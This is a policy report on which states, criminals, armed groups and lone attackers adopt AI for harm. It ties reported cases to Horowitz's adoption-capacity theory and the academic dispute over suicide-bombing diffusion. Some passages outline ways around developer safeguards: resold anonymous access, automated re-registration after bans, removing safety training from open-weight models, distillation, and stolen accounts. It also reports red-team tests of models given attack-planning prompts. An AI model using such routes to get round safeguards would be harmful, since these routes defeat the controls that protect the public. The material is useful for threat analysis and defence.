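# Which state and non-state actors will adopt advanced AI for harm, and why

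## The actors, the harms and the ways of obtaining AI

General-purpose AI models are programs that can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Anyone with an internet connection can use one through services such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, including people who mean harm. State intelligence services, ransomware gangs (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment), insurgent groups and lone attackers all have access today. This report is about which of them will make AI part of how they work, how they will get it, and why the others will not.

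It helps to begin with the organisations, because access alone doesn't explain which of them will adopt advanced AI for harm. Organisations ignore most of the tools within their reach, either because a new tool costs money and disrupts habits or because the old way works well enough.

### Who the actors are

States have the most money. This category includes armed forces, intelligence services and police, as well as the hacking groups that work for them. States want intelligence, military advantage or tighter control over their own population, and they employ hundreds or thousands of people. They have little to fear from their own police, whom they control. Pressure on them comes from abroad, through sanctions, export rules and retaliation.

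Criminal groups want profit and will drop a tool that doesn't make them money. They can range from a fraud ring of three people to a ransomware syndicate with dozens of staff. Police can arrest them and seize their servers, though many work from countries whose governments leave them alone.

An armed group is a terrorist or insurgent organisation with political or religious aims. Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-eastern Nigeria, comes up repeatedly in the evidence on AI. Such a group can have thousands of fighters and an income from taxes and ransoms but hardly any engineers. It also risks an air strike if a phone signal or an informer reveals its location.

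A lone attacker has one person's savings and skills, and usually plans a single attack. The attacker needs to stay unnoticed only until the day of the attack, so a chat record on a company's servers may not be much of a deterrent, even if it would later lead to a conviction.

The classes overlap (North Korea's state hackers also steal money), and each covers a wide range of actors. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) offers finer scales. The budget scale has five bands, from under $1,000 to over $10 million. The organisation scale runs from one to four people who do every job themselves to an institution of a hundred or more that retains its knowledge when any member leaves. Other scales cover technical skill, expertise in the weapon or method, equipment, and time (from under a day to over six months). Zhang insists that no single scale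 determines how dangerous an actor is. A small extremist cell could be poor and badly equipped but still have expertise and plenty of patience.

Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that some described the people they worry about more precisely than others. Magic, which builds coding models, described someone with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Other companies wrote only "terrorists" or "well-resourced", and several described nobody. The word "terrorists" covers both a sixteen-year-old with a knife and an organisation that governs territory, and a safeguard that stops one may not stop the other.

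### What counts as harm

The harms at issue are deliberate: attacks on people, intrusion into computer systems, fraud, and repression by governments. This list closely follows *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an early attempt to survey the whole subject. The paper "loosely" defines malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It divides the subject into digital, physical and political security. Political security includes surveillance and repression, so the paper covers governments that profile their critics as well as gangs that empty bank accounts. It excludes accidents and indirect damage such as mass unemployment.

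Brundage and colleagues judge harm from the victim's point of view, but concede that readers may draw the boundary of malicious use elsewhere. State militaries are hard to classify. A drone strike harms the soldier it kills, yet the army that launched it may be defending its country against invasion and obeying the laws of war. Excluding everything lawful would leave out much state repression as well as self-defence, because governments write their own laws, and a police force that uses facial recognition to track dissidents may well have a statute behind it. Espionage is no easier to classify, since nearly every state both practises and punishes it. It seems better to include militaries and spies, because they face the same decision about adopting AI as other actors, and to accept that some of what they do with it is not wrong.

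### How developers make and share models

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training sets them. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The first stage uses the most computing power, or compute, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

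Running a finished model takes compute too, but far less each time than training it, even though newer models use more than older ones did because they write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. This difference between training and running matters a great deal for who can have AI. Training is an industrial project, but whoever has the resulting file and a suitable machine can use the model without repeating the training.

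Two cheaper kinds of training start from an existing model. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller body of data to change what it does. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Distillation trains a weaker "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" model, using the teacher's outputs. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers got highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation relies on a stronger model, it cannot by itself advance the frontier of AI, but it can spread the capabilities of frontier models.

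Developers then choose how to release the model. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and shut accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and Zhang stresses that the developer can then no longer recall it, monitor it or stop users from training the safety behaviour out of it. Some release arrangements fall between these two. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months.

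Bengio and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year later, the strongest public models often complete software work that takes a skilled person a day or more, and users can run them together in large numbers. Studies of misuse that used 2025 models therefore probably understate what the same people could do today.

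### Routes to a model

An actor who wants AI has four ways to get it:

- Build one. A leading model demands hundreds of millions of dollars, a great many chips, and specialist staff.
- Rent access to a closed model. This demands an account, a way to pay, and a developer who doesn't notice what the customer is doing.
- Adapt an open-weight model. This demands a machine to run it on, owned or hired, and somebody who can set it up and perhaps fine-tune it.
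- Steal or copy one. This demands a break-in at a company that guards its weights, or a long series of queries to the model that the thief wants to imitate.

Actors who use AI through a developer's service can lose access if the developer closes their account. Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* reported that OpenAI had closed the account of the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, eight months before the shooting there in which eight people died. OpenAI did not alert the police at the time. Closing the account controlled access to one service but did not prevent the attack. A market also helps actors get around account closures. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes intermediaries who sell anonymous access to premium models, and automated schemes that open new accounts as fast as the developer closes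 old ones.

AI can be stolen in several ways. Thieves seem to target other people's subscriptions most often. Underground prices for compromised AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, and in one case an intruder used a leaked credential to set up AI services and powerful computers inside the victim's cloud account. Such a thief can use the model for free but doesn't have a copy of it, and the developer can cut off access once someone notices the theft.

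Stealing a model's weights is far harder. Zhang summarises a scale from the research institute RAND that ranks would-be thieves in five tiers. A single skilled professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 is near the bottom, cybercrime syndicates and insiders are in the middle, and the highest-priority operations of the most capable states are at the top. In its safety policy, which Zhang also quotes, Google DeepMind infers that the poorly resourced actors who would gain most from a model's help with chemical and biological weapons are unlikely to be able to steal one.

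Distillation falls between renting a model and stealing it. The copier pays for ordinary access, collects the model's answers and trains another model on them. iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state backed hackers* reports that Google saw a rise in such attempts in late 2025. Training the new model still requires staff and compute that most lone attackers lack, and they would find it easier to download an open-weight model anyway.

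An actor can obtain AI in more than one way. A state can train its own model for domestic surveillance while its hackers rent an American one. A gang that loses its accounts can switch to an open-weight model the same evening if it has someone who knows how to run one.

### Trial, adoption and uplift

Writers on AI and violence often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that somebody tried a tool, that an organisation adopted it (made it part of how it regularly works), and that it gave its user uplift (let them do more than they could without AI). A group that adopts AI thoroughly can gain less from it than one person gains from a single evening's use.

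Examples of harmful actors trying out AI are easy to find. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) mentions a China-linked state group that was experimenting with AI tools. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, identifies at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. The plotters used it in different ways. DW reported that the sixteen-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. The attacker did use AI, but since a stabbing doesn't require a chatbot, help with the manifesto is not evidence that AI helped with the attack.

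Evidence that a group has adopted AI should show a change in the organisation itself. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and found that both of the group's factions had set up dedicated AI units, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. A group under military attack has few people to spare, so a dedicated unit suggests more than curiosity. In Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), one former fighter explained the use of AI: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* quotes Juelich's conclusion that others have "significantly underestimated" how far terrorist groups have adopted AI. Such interviews are good evidence that a group uses AI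 routinely but weaker evidence that AI improves its attacks, because a fighter who credits AI with a better attack cannot know how the attack would have gone without it.

Adoption is a poor fit as a concept for lone attackers. Someone who plans a single attack has no organisation to change and may never use what they learned again, so the useful questions are whether they tried AI and whether it helped.

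Striking numbers about criminals could usually mean any of the three. CyberInsider reported that one profit-seeking actor used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large operation to steal login details in under six hours. That might be a first experiment or routine work. The CBS News headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* is even vaguer, because "linked" could cover both a gang that polished its ransom note with a chatbot and a gang whose agents found a way into the victim's systems. Watching the same population over time gives better evidence of adoption, and the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who increasingly move past basic prompting to autonomous teams of agents.

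Uplift is the hardest to show, because it requires comparing what an actor did with AI to what the same actor would have done without it. Experiments can make this comparison by including a group without AI. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave novices a set of biosecurity knowledge tasks. Those with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search. The trial showed uplift in the strict sense, but only at answering questions, which is some way short of building a working weapon.

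Others use the word "uplift" more freely. The monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models and found that around a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker "usable uplift", according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026). Open models without their safety controls complied almost every time. The test measured how readily models give help that looks usable. It had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the same help an attacker could have found in a search engine or a manual. The same organisation counts over thirty public cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, and Novinky.cz reports that it puts the associated deaths at more than seventy. The count doesn't show how many of those people would have lived if the attackers had not had AI.

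Actors can use AI heavily without any visible gain. Google Threat Intelligence Group found operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia using AI to make political propaganda and to do routine tasks such as research and translation. The analysts concluded that none of these uses had given the campaigns a breakthrough capability.

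## Money and organisational change: a theory of who adopts new weapons

Armies and armed groups were deciding whether to adopt new ways of fighting long before AI existed, and enough of those decisions are recorded to test theories about what drives them. One influential theory is adoption-capacity theory, which Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Horowitz argued that to adopt a military innovation, an actor needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to use it.

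Horowitz uses "innovation" to mean a change in how armed forces fight, with or without a new device. In the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. Horowitz (2018) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the Prussian army was the first to work out how to use them together, and that other armies then had to reorganise to catch up.

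### The two demands

Financial intensity is the amount of money an innovation takes to adopt. It depends mainly on the price of each unit, according to the summary of the theory in Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*. Horowitz rates it lower for technologies that civilians also use. For example, companies built railways around the world to ship goods quickly, so no army could keep a lead in them for long.

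Organisational capital is harder to pin down. Horowitz takes the idea from business research, where it covers whatever makes a company worth more than its physical assets. For an army, it is the ability to change doctrine, education and training when the character of war changes. Nobody can observe that directly, so he uses three indicators:

- Critical task focus is how narrowly an organisation defines its job. The US Army in Vietnam saw its job as applying overwhelming firepower, measured success by counting bodies, and found it hard to learn counterinsurgency. Organisations that think about goals rather than methods can change their methods more easily.
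- Experimentation is how much an organisation spends on trying out new ways of working. For national armies, Horowitz uses budget data.
- Organisational age, for a national army, runs from the last change of regime or the last major war that the country lost. In an older organisation more people can block a change, and more of them owe their rank to skills that the change would make less valuable.

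Horowitz estimates how much organisational capital an innovation demands by looking at its first adopter. If that adopter was young and had a broad idea of its task, he infers that later adopters will need to be similar. An actor succeeds only if it has enough money and enough organisational capital, and a surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortage of the other. The Soviet Union spent decades trying to master carrier warfare and failed.

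The theory becomes circular if we infer an army's capacity to adopt an innovation from the fact that it did. Horowitz therefore insists on measuring capacity as it stood before the innovation appeared. The reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies still finds the concept too loose, and adds that an organisation may have grown old because it is good at adapting.

### What the theory predicts

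Expensive innovations tend to strengthen states that are already rich, and cheap ones threaten them. Innovations that demand a lot of organisational change give the first adopter a longer lead. The richest states can struggle to adopt them because their bureaucracies are often the most rigid, and this can shift power towards smaller, more nimble actors. According to the publisher's description of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, such shifts make conflict more likely.

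| Money needed | Organisational change needed | How the innovation spreads | Who gains | Horowitz's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Slowly, to very few | A rich first adopter, for a long time | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | As far as states can afford it | Rich states, then others as costs fall | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Unevenly: flexible organisations adopt and rigid ones don't | Small, adaptable actors | Suicide bombing |
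| Low | Low | Quickly and widely | Nobody for long | None |

The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was also the world's best navy at using battleships, and at first it wanted carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could attack on its own. Even after this had clearly worked, few navies could copy it, because launching and recovering aircraft while coordinating with the rest of a fleet is very difficult. By 2018, China's navy had been working on it for two decades and was only beginning to get good at it. Most countries gave up on carriers and bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten other countries' carriers, according to another review of the book, Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

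Horowitz rates the battlefleets of the years before the First World War as medium in both the money and the organisational change they demanded. When Britain launched the dreadnought, a battleship far superior to earlier ones, it made its own large fleet out of date along with everyone else's. Germany started behind but gained on Britain, partly because it had no old fleet to convert or abandon.

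Nuclear weapons are enormously expensive, but they require little organisational change, since even a crude bomb gives a state great power. A government can pay for them over many years. The cost has fallen as information has spread and more scientists have gained nuclear experience, which has allowed poorer states to acquire them.

The nuclear case also shows a limit of the theory. North Korea built the bomb despite having one of the world's poorest economies, while South Korea abandoned its programme once the United States extended its nuclear protection. A reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies uses both examples to argue that the threats a state faces may matter more than its capacity. Horowitz answers that a strong motive can explain who tries to adopt an innovation but not who succeeds, and he doesn't claim to explain what states want. That is reasonable if another theory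 explains motives, but it becomes a problem when his theory is the only one used to explain why an actor did nothing.

### Suicide bombing and the al-Qaeda visit to Hezbollah

Suicide bombing is the case that matters most here, because the adopters were armed groups rather than states. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), Horowitz treats it as an innovation that requires little money but a lot of organisational change. By one often-cited estimate, the materials for a bomb cost $150. But a group has to find people willing to kill themselves, which takes a good deal of social reinforcement. It also has to train them differently, since there is little point in teaching them to avoid capture or resist interrogation. In each attack it loses a member and everything that member knows. Hamas eventually stopped using trained members and recruited people from the community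 for single operations.

Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members in the mid-1990s, but it had mostly financed and trained others and had never carried out a major attack of its own. When Osama bin Laden decided to change that, he sent senior commanders and operatives to learn from Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia group that had made suicide bombing famous. He considered Hezbollah the experts, even though al-Qaeda was Sunni and disagreed with them on theology, and Hezbollah hadn't carried out a suicide attack in years. He reportedly told his people to study the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut. Al-Qaeda used what they learned in its 1998 attacks on two American embassies in East Africa.

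Horowitz draws two lessons from this story, which he takes from the 9/11 Commission's report. Al-Qaeda needed tacit knowledge, skill that people pick up from practice or a teacher, and neither money nor enthusiasm could replace it. The group also had no established way of operating for the new method to disrupt, so it could use what it learned.

### The test on 233 groups

Most research on suicide terrorism had looked only at groups that used it, so Horowitz compared them with groups that did not. He started with a database of 823 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006. To exclude groups that barely existed, he kept only those that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. That left 233 groups, of which 41 had used suicide attacks.

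He had no systematic data on how these groups experimented or how they saw their task, so he used a group's age as a proxy for its organisational capital as a whole. He calculated age by subtracting the founding year from 2006. The Provisional IRA, formed in 1969, scored 37, and Hamas, formed in 1988, scored 18.

Groups with higher scores were less likely to have adopted. With no other variables in the model, each additional year lowered the odds of adoption by about 6 per cent. (The odds are the probability that a group adopts divided by the probability that it doesn't.) Horowitz then let the effect of age differ between religious and non-religious groups. Without its control variables, the fitted equation is:

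log odds of adoption = constant + 3.225 × religious − 0.010 × age − 0.095 × (age × religious)

The variable "religious" equals 1 for a group with a religious motive and 0 otherwise. For a non-religious group, each further year of age multiplies the odds of adopting by about 0.99, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. For a religious group, the two age terms add up to −0.105, so each year multiplies the odds by about 0.90. Horowitz puts a religious group's probability of adopting at 50 to 60 per cent in its first five years, falling to 27 per cent by year fifteen and 15 per cent by year twenty-two. For non-religious groups, the probability never exceeds 7.5 per cent, even in the first five years.

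So the result is narrower than the theory, which should apply to any organisation. Horowitz's explanation is that religious networks spread the necessary knowledge between groups, and that groups outside them often had nobody to learn from. The major exception is the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, who were not religiously motivated. They carried out 191 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003, almost as many as all Middle Eastern groups combined. However, some of their members had trained with groups in the Middle East and North Africa.

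Links between groups were also strongly associated with adoption. The odds of adopting were about six times as high for a group with strong ties to al-Qaeda as for an otherwise similar group without them. Horowitz also mapped the contacts between adopters and found that nearly all adopters had a direct or indirect connection to an earlier one, mostly through Hezbollah or al-Qaeda. In 1992, for example, Israel deported 415 Palestinians, most of them Hamas members, to Lebanon, where Hezbollah apparently trained some of them. Groups could also learn at a distance, as Hamas did from reports of the Tamil Tigers' suicide vests.

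Groups may look for a teacher only after they have decided to adopt, in which case the links result from the decision rather than cause it. Horowitz replies that if groups need a teacher at all, the know-how must be hard to get without one. That seems right, but it makes the links better evidence about how groups adopt than about why they do.

### The groups that did not adopt

Some of the most accomplished armed groups of the 1970s adopted suicide bombing late or never. Fatah, the leading faction in the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), was expert at hijackings and armed assaults. It turned to suicide attacks only in the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, through a new wing called the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade. ETA, the Basque separatist group, never adopted suicide bombing.

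The Provisional IRA didn't adopt suicide bombing either. It organised itself like a regular army, with brigades, battalions and a general headquarters, and it was good at improving the methods it already had. Its documents list the safety of its members and avoiding civilian casualties among the tests of a successful operation. At one point it did threaten drivers' families to force the drivers to deliver car bombs, but Horowitz doesn't count this as suicide bombing because the drivers were not members.

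The Provisional IRA may have been unable to adopt suicide bombing, or it may not have wanted to. Horowitz emphasises its age and command structure as obstacles. The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca argue that the group depended on a public that would have turned against it after heavy civilian casualties. Horowitz considers the two explanations compatible, and for a single group they may well be. But a statistical test must distinguish them, because a group that could have adopted suicide bombing and chose not to is not evidence that organisational obstacles hinder adoption.

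Horowitz assumed that all groups under constant threat of extinction have an inherent interest in a tactic with a reputation for success. If so, any group that fails to adopt it must lack the capacity.

### The dispute with Gilli and Gilli

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the suicide-bombing data in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that the case no longer supported adoption-capacity theory once they had corrected problems in the research design. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and they answered him in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*. They call his book a cornerstone of the field and agree that organisations matter for military innovation in general, as they have themselves argued about drones. They dispute only that organisational limits explain who took up suicide bombing.

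Their most damaging point is that Horowitz's age score does not measure how long a group existed, because he counted the years from its founding to 2006. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year scores 23, the same as one that formed that year and fought on for more than two decades, and there is no reason to think that the first ever became bureaucratic. The score records only when a group formed, and 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those attacks and the wars that followed may have created groups that wanted to use suicide bombing from the start. If so, recent groups would adopt it more often even if organisational rigidity had no effect.

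This also changes what Horowitz's probabilities mean. In his data, a religious group "in its first five years" is one that formed in the five years before 2006, when the tactic was most popular. His figures therefore can't show what happens to one group as it ages.

Horowitz replied that the theory concerns whether a group formed before or after an innovation first appeared. Groups that already existed when suicide bombing appeared in the early 1980s had settled habits that later groups lacked. He also ran new tests that took account of each group's last active year and dropped groups that had ceased to exist before 1987, when the tactic was still rare. Gilli and Gilli welcomed the tests but said they did not solve the main problem. A group that formed in 1987 also saw far more suicide attacks in its first ten years than one that formed in 1977, so it had more examples to imitate, and imitation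 could produce the same pattern as flexibility.

In his defence, Horowitz pointed to a table in the original article that gives the adopters' actual ages when they first used the tactic. Many were only a few years old. But the table includes no non-adopters for comparison, and about two thirds of the first uses date from 2002 or later, so the same objection applies.

The two sides also disagreed about the effect of group size. Gilli and Gilli argued that research on business innovation concerns large organisations as much as old ones, and that Horowitz had suggested in a footnote that larger groups might adopt less. When they tested this, they found either that size had no effect or that larger groups adopted more. Horowitz objected that their size categories were too coarse, with one covering groups of 100 to 1,000 members. His own tests with size gave much the same results as theirs.

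#### How mechanised the enemy's army is

To separate the will to adopt from the capacity, Gilli and Gilli needed a measure of how much a group stood to gain. They used the mechanisation of the enemy's army, measured as the number of tanks and other armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers. They reasoned that well-protected soldiers are hard to hit with ordinary guns and bombs, so a group that faces them has more reason to try suicide attacks. Groups with more mechanised enemies were more likely to adopt them. When Gilli and Gilli added this variable to the model, organisational age lost statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level in seven of the nine versions.

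Horowitz objected that the number of armoured vehicles has little to do with the targets. Suicide bombers mostly attack things that don't move, such as bases and police stations, and Hamas attacked Israeli buses in the 1990s. He also noted that the data stop in 2001, before the years with the most suicide attacks. Gilli and Gilli answered that a state which armours its patrols is unlikely to leave its bases exposed. By their count, 64.5 per cent of suicide attacks hit security targets and 12.2 per cent political ones, and they regard both kinds as generally hard to attack. They left out later years because countries raised military spending in response to suicide attacks, so causation would run both ways. As a further check, they used vehicle numbers from 1981 alone, before the first attack in the data.

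This evidence doesn't fully support either side. Gilli and Gilli's count of security targets shows less about protection than they suggest, because a police station counts as a security target however well it is guarded. Their measure of mechanisation also describes the enemy state, so it can't explain differences between groups that fight the same army. Hamas and Fatah both faced Israel, but Hamas took up suicide bombing years earlier. Horowitz's explanation, that Fatah was older and attached to other methods, fits this case better than mechanisation does. Another possible explanation is that Fatah's leaders spent much of the 1990s negotiating with Israel and so had a political reason to hold back.

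The age result is weak evidence, because it may reflect rigid organisations, the fashion for suicide bombing after 2001, or both, and we can't tell from the data which. The theory could still be right, since failing to find a significant effect in noisy data doesn't show that there is none. The finding on links is more reliable. Gilli and Gilli credit Horowitz with testing whether groups learn from those that have mastered a method, and they don't contest the result. However, groups with ties to al-Qaeda shared its aims as well as its knowledge, so learning may not fully explain the finding.

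The dispute also suggests that the best evidence that an actor was unable to adopt a weapon or tactic is a serious attempt that failed, like the Soviet attempt to adopt carriers. Horowitz mentions that the FARC, the Colombian guerrilla movement, reportedly tried suicide bombing and failed. A group that never tried may have been unable, uninterested or content with what it had.

### Where AI fits

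General-purpose AI fits in more than one place in the table of combinations, because the money and organisational change it requires depend on how an actor gets it and uses it. Building a frontier model belongs in the same place as the aircraft carrier, while renting or adapting an existing model takes little money.

In 2018 Horowitz noted that AI is expensive to create but cheap to copy, and he left open which would matter more. If the hardware stayed too expensive for companies in most countries, AI would spread only through trade, agreements between governments, or espionage, and the leaders would keep their advantage. If commercial developers drove progress and military uses resembled civilian ones, AI would spread quickly and followers would soon catch up. He compared the second case to the rivalry among many countries over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century, rather than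 to the two-sided space race.

The cost of hardware keeps most countries from building frontier models, but commercial developers quickly spread their use. Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task, and he expected that some military systems, such as software to coordinate a whole battle, would have no civilian equivalent and would be hard to copy. That may still be true for armies, but the difficulty of copying military systems offers little protection against criminals and armed groups, who need AI for much the same things as everyone else, such as writing, translation, research and code.

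Military uses of AI differ far more in the organisational change they require than in their price. Horowitz contrasts two American projects. Project Maven used AI to sort through drone video, without threatening anyone's status or changing the rest of the armed forces. The X-47B was an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. The navy declined to develop it into an armed aircraft and spent the money on a drone that refuels piloted jets. Horowitz attributes the failure to fund the X-47B to bureaucratic resistance. He expects AI that helps to run battles to be even harder to adopt, because armies would have to create new specialisms and promote the people who understand them.

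The same distinction applies to groups other than armies, though the theory does not cover lone attackers. A fraud ring that uses a chatbot to write its messages keeps the same scheme and the same people, so the theory would predict fast, wide adoption and no lasting advantage for the first adopters. A ransomware gang that hands whole break-ins to AI agents has to rethink the role of its human hackers. Boko Haram's dedicated AI units suggest that the group was willing to change its structure.

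Because AI costs little, a group's willingness to use it also matters more. Horowitz's assumption that every group wants an effective new tactic was doubtful for suicide bombing, and it is more doubtful for a general-purpose tool whose benefit depends on the task. When a group that could easily open an account doesn't use AI, lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. Its members may fear surveillance, have nobody who can make the tool useful, or already have a method that works.

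Horowitz has made largely the same argument since 2018. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he argues that because AI has so many uses, being first will bring only a limited advantage in most of them, and that using it well in war could require considerable organisational change. When an interviewer in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* asked what would convince him that AI was the next stealth bomber or nuclear weapon, he rejected the comparison because AI is "not a specific widget". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he argues similarly that most countries' missiles and attack drones are not as good as an American Tomahawk missile, but so many countries now have simple ones that the military balance can shift anyway.

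Other publications also contrast the high cost of leading with the low cost of imitating. Chatham House (2026) suggests that a fall in AI company valuations could shift attention from costly frontier models to open-source ones, which would help smaller countries compete by applying AI instead of building it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether AI that matches the full range of human abilities would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. Under Horowitz's theory, the answer depends largely on whether only the builders have such a system or others can soon rent and copy it.

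Horowitz's most recent article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), adds to his original theory an account of how people misjudge a technology. He describes "hype periods", when people think a technology works better than it does, and later "trust gaps", when it works better than they think. He is writing about nuclear-armed states, and he argues that psychology and organisational behaviour will shape their use of AI more than the technology itself will. Adoption-capacity theory assumes that the first successful user has shown everyone how valuable an innovation is. With AI the value changes every few months, and an organisation can easily misjudge it. A group might reorganise around a tool that isn't yet good enough, or be disappointed by an early version and ignore a later one that is.

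## What terrorist groups adopted in the past and what they passed over

Suicide bombing spread quickly among some armed groups, but most terrorist violence changes slowly. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian. Politicians have repeatedly expected terrorists to use more advanced methods. Tony Blair justified the invasion of Iraq in 2003 partly by the danger that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction, and in 2009 Barack Obama warned that al-Qaeda wanted to launch a cyberattack on the United States. By May 2026, nobody had confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

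### Why groups stay with what works

A failed experiment hurts an armed group more than it hurts an army. CSIS gives the example of a new type of bomb that doesn't explode, which wastes scarce money and time and makes the group look incompetent. Other mistakes can expose a whole network or provoke a government into retaliating. Every test also increases the chance that informers or surveillance will reveal who is involved. Few groups have scientists or engineers who could get a new method right in a handful of attempts.

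The old methods are also hard to improve on. A shooting, or a lorry driven into a crowd, already produces the fear and news coverage a group wants, and it takes little skill. A new weapon has to be enough of an improvement on the rifle to justify the risk of learning to use it.

But danger can also push groups to change. Police and armies learn to counter familiar methods, as the British did in the 1970s and 1980s when they developed ways to inspect and disarm the Provisional IRA's bombs remotely. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, treat innovation as necessary for terrorist groups' survival but also risky. Many groups compromise by adjusting or combining methods that already work. The attackers of 11 September 2001 combined two well-established methods, hijacking and suicide attack. In 2023 the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one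 of its members into Punjab.

Terrorist groups have been much bolder with communications than with weapons. They were early users of mass newspapers in the nineteenth century, television in the twentieth and social media in the twenty-first. At its height, Islamic State used commercial social media better than most governments did. Publicity is a large part of terrorism's purpose, so groups have a strong reason to learn how to use new media. The consequences of failure probably matter too. A group loses an afternoon's work if nobody watches its propaganda video, but it can lose a whole cell if a bomb goes off early. If so, it would be better to ask what a group would lose if a particular experiment failed than to assume that terrorists are conservative in general.

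### What makes a technology attractive

Scholars have drawn up two lists of traits to predict which technologies terrorists will adopt. In 2007, the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman published a list of nine traits whose initials spell MURDEROUS. They drew on situational crime prevention, which studies what makes a crime easy or hard to commit in a given setting. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a historian of terrorism and technology, set out ten similar traits in her 2020 book *Power to the People*. The nineteen traits overlap a good deal and fit into three categories: what the technology can do, how easily a terrorist can get and use it, and what it achieves.

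| Category | Clarke and Newman | Cronin |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Multi-purpose, removable, reliable | Multi-use, transportable, concealable, mature, customisable |
| Availability | Undetectable, obtainable, uncomplicated, safe | Accessible, cheap, simple to use, commercially available |
| Effect | Destructive, enjoyable | Effective |

"Effect" includes the impression an attack makes on an audience as well as the physical damage. "Safe" means safe for the attacker.

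Nobody has empirically validated either list. All three authors already knew which weapons terrorists had used, so the fact that the lists fit guns, knives and cars is weak evidence for them. The traits also have no weights, so a reader can't tell whether a very destructive weapon that is hard to obtain should score above a weak one that anybody can buy. The lists seem more useful for ruling technologies out. A nerve agent is neither easy to obtain nor safe to handle, which largely explains why terrorists rarely use one. But thousands of cheap, mature consumer products have most of the traits, and terrorists ignore nearly all of them.

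Broekaert and Clarke apply Cronin's theory to the attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. The attacker, inspired by Islamic State, scouted the French Quarter with smart glasses and used a peer-to-peer service to rent an electric truck, perhaps because it was quiet. Both were available on the open market, as the theory would predict. He then drove the truck into a crowd, a method that requires no new technology.

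Affordance theory explains how terrorists find uses for a technology that its designer never intended. The psychologist James Gibson coined the term "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. A tree can be a refuge, a source of food or a lookout post, depending on the animal. In technology, an affordance is something a particular user can do with a tool, whether or not its maker intended it. Later writers added hidden affordances, which are real but hard to notice, and false ones, where the user thinks a tool can do something it can't.

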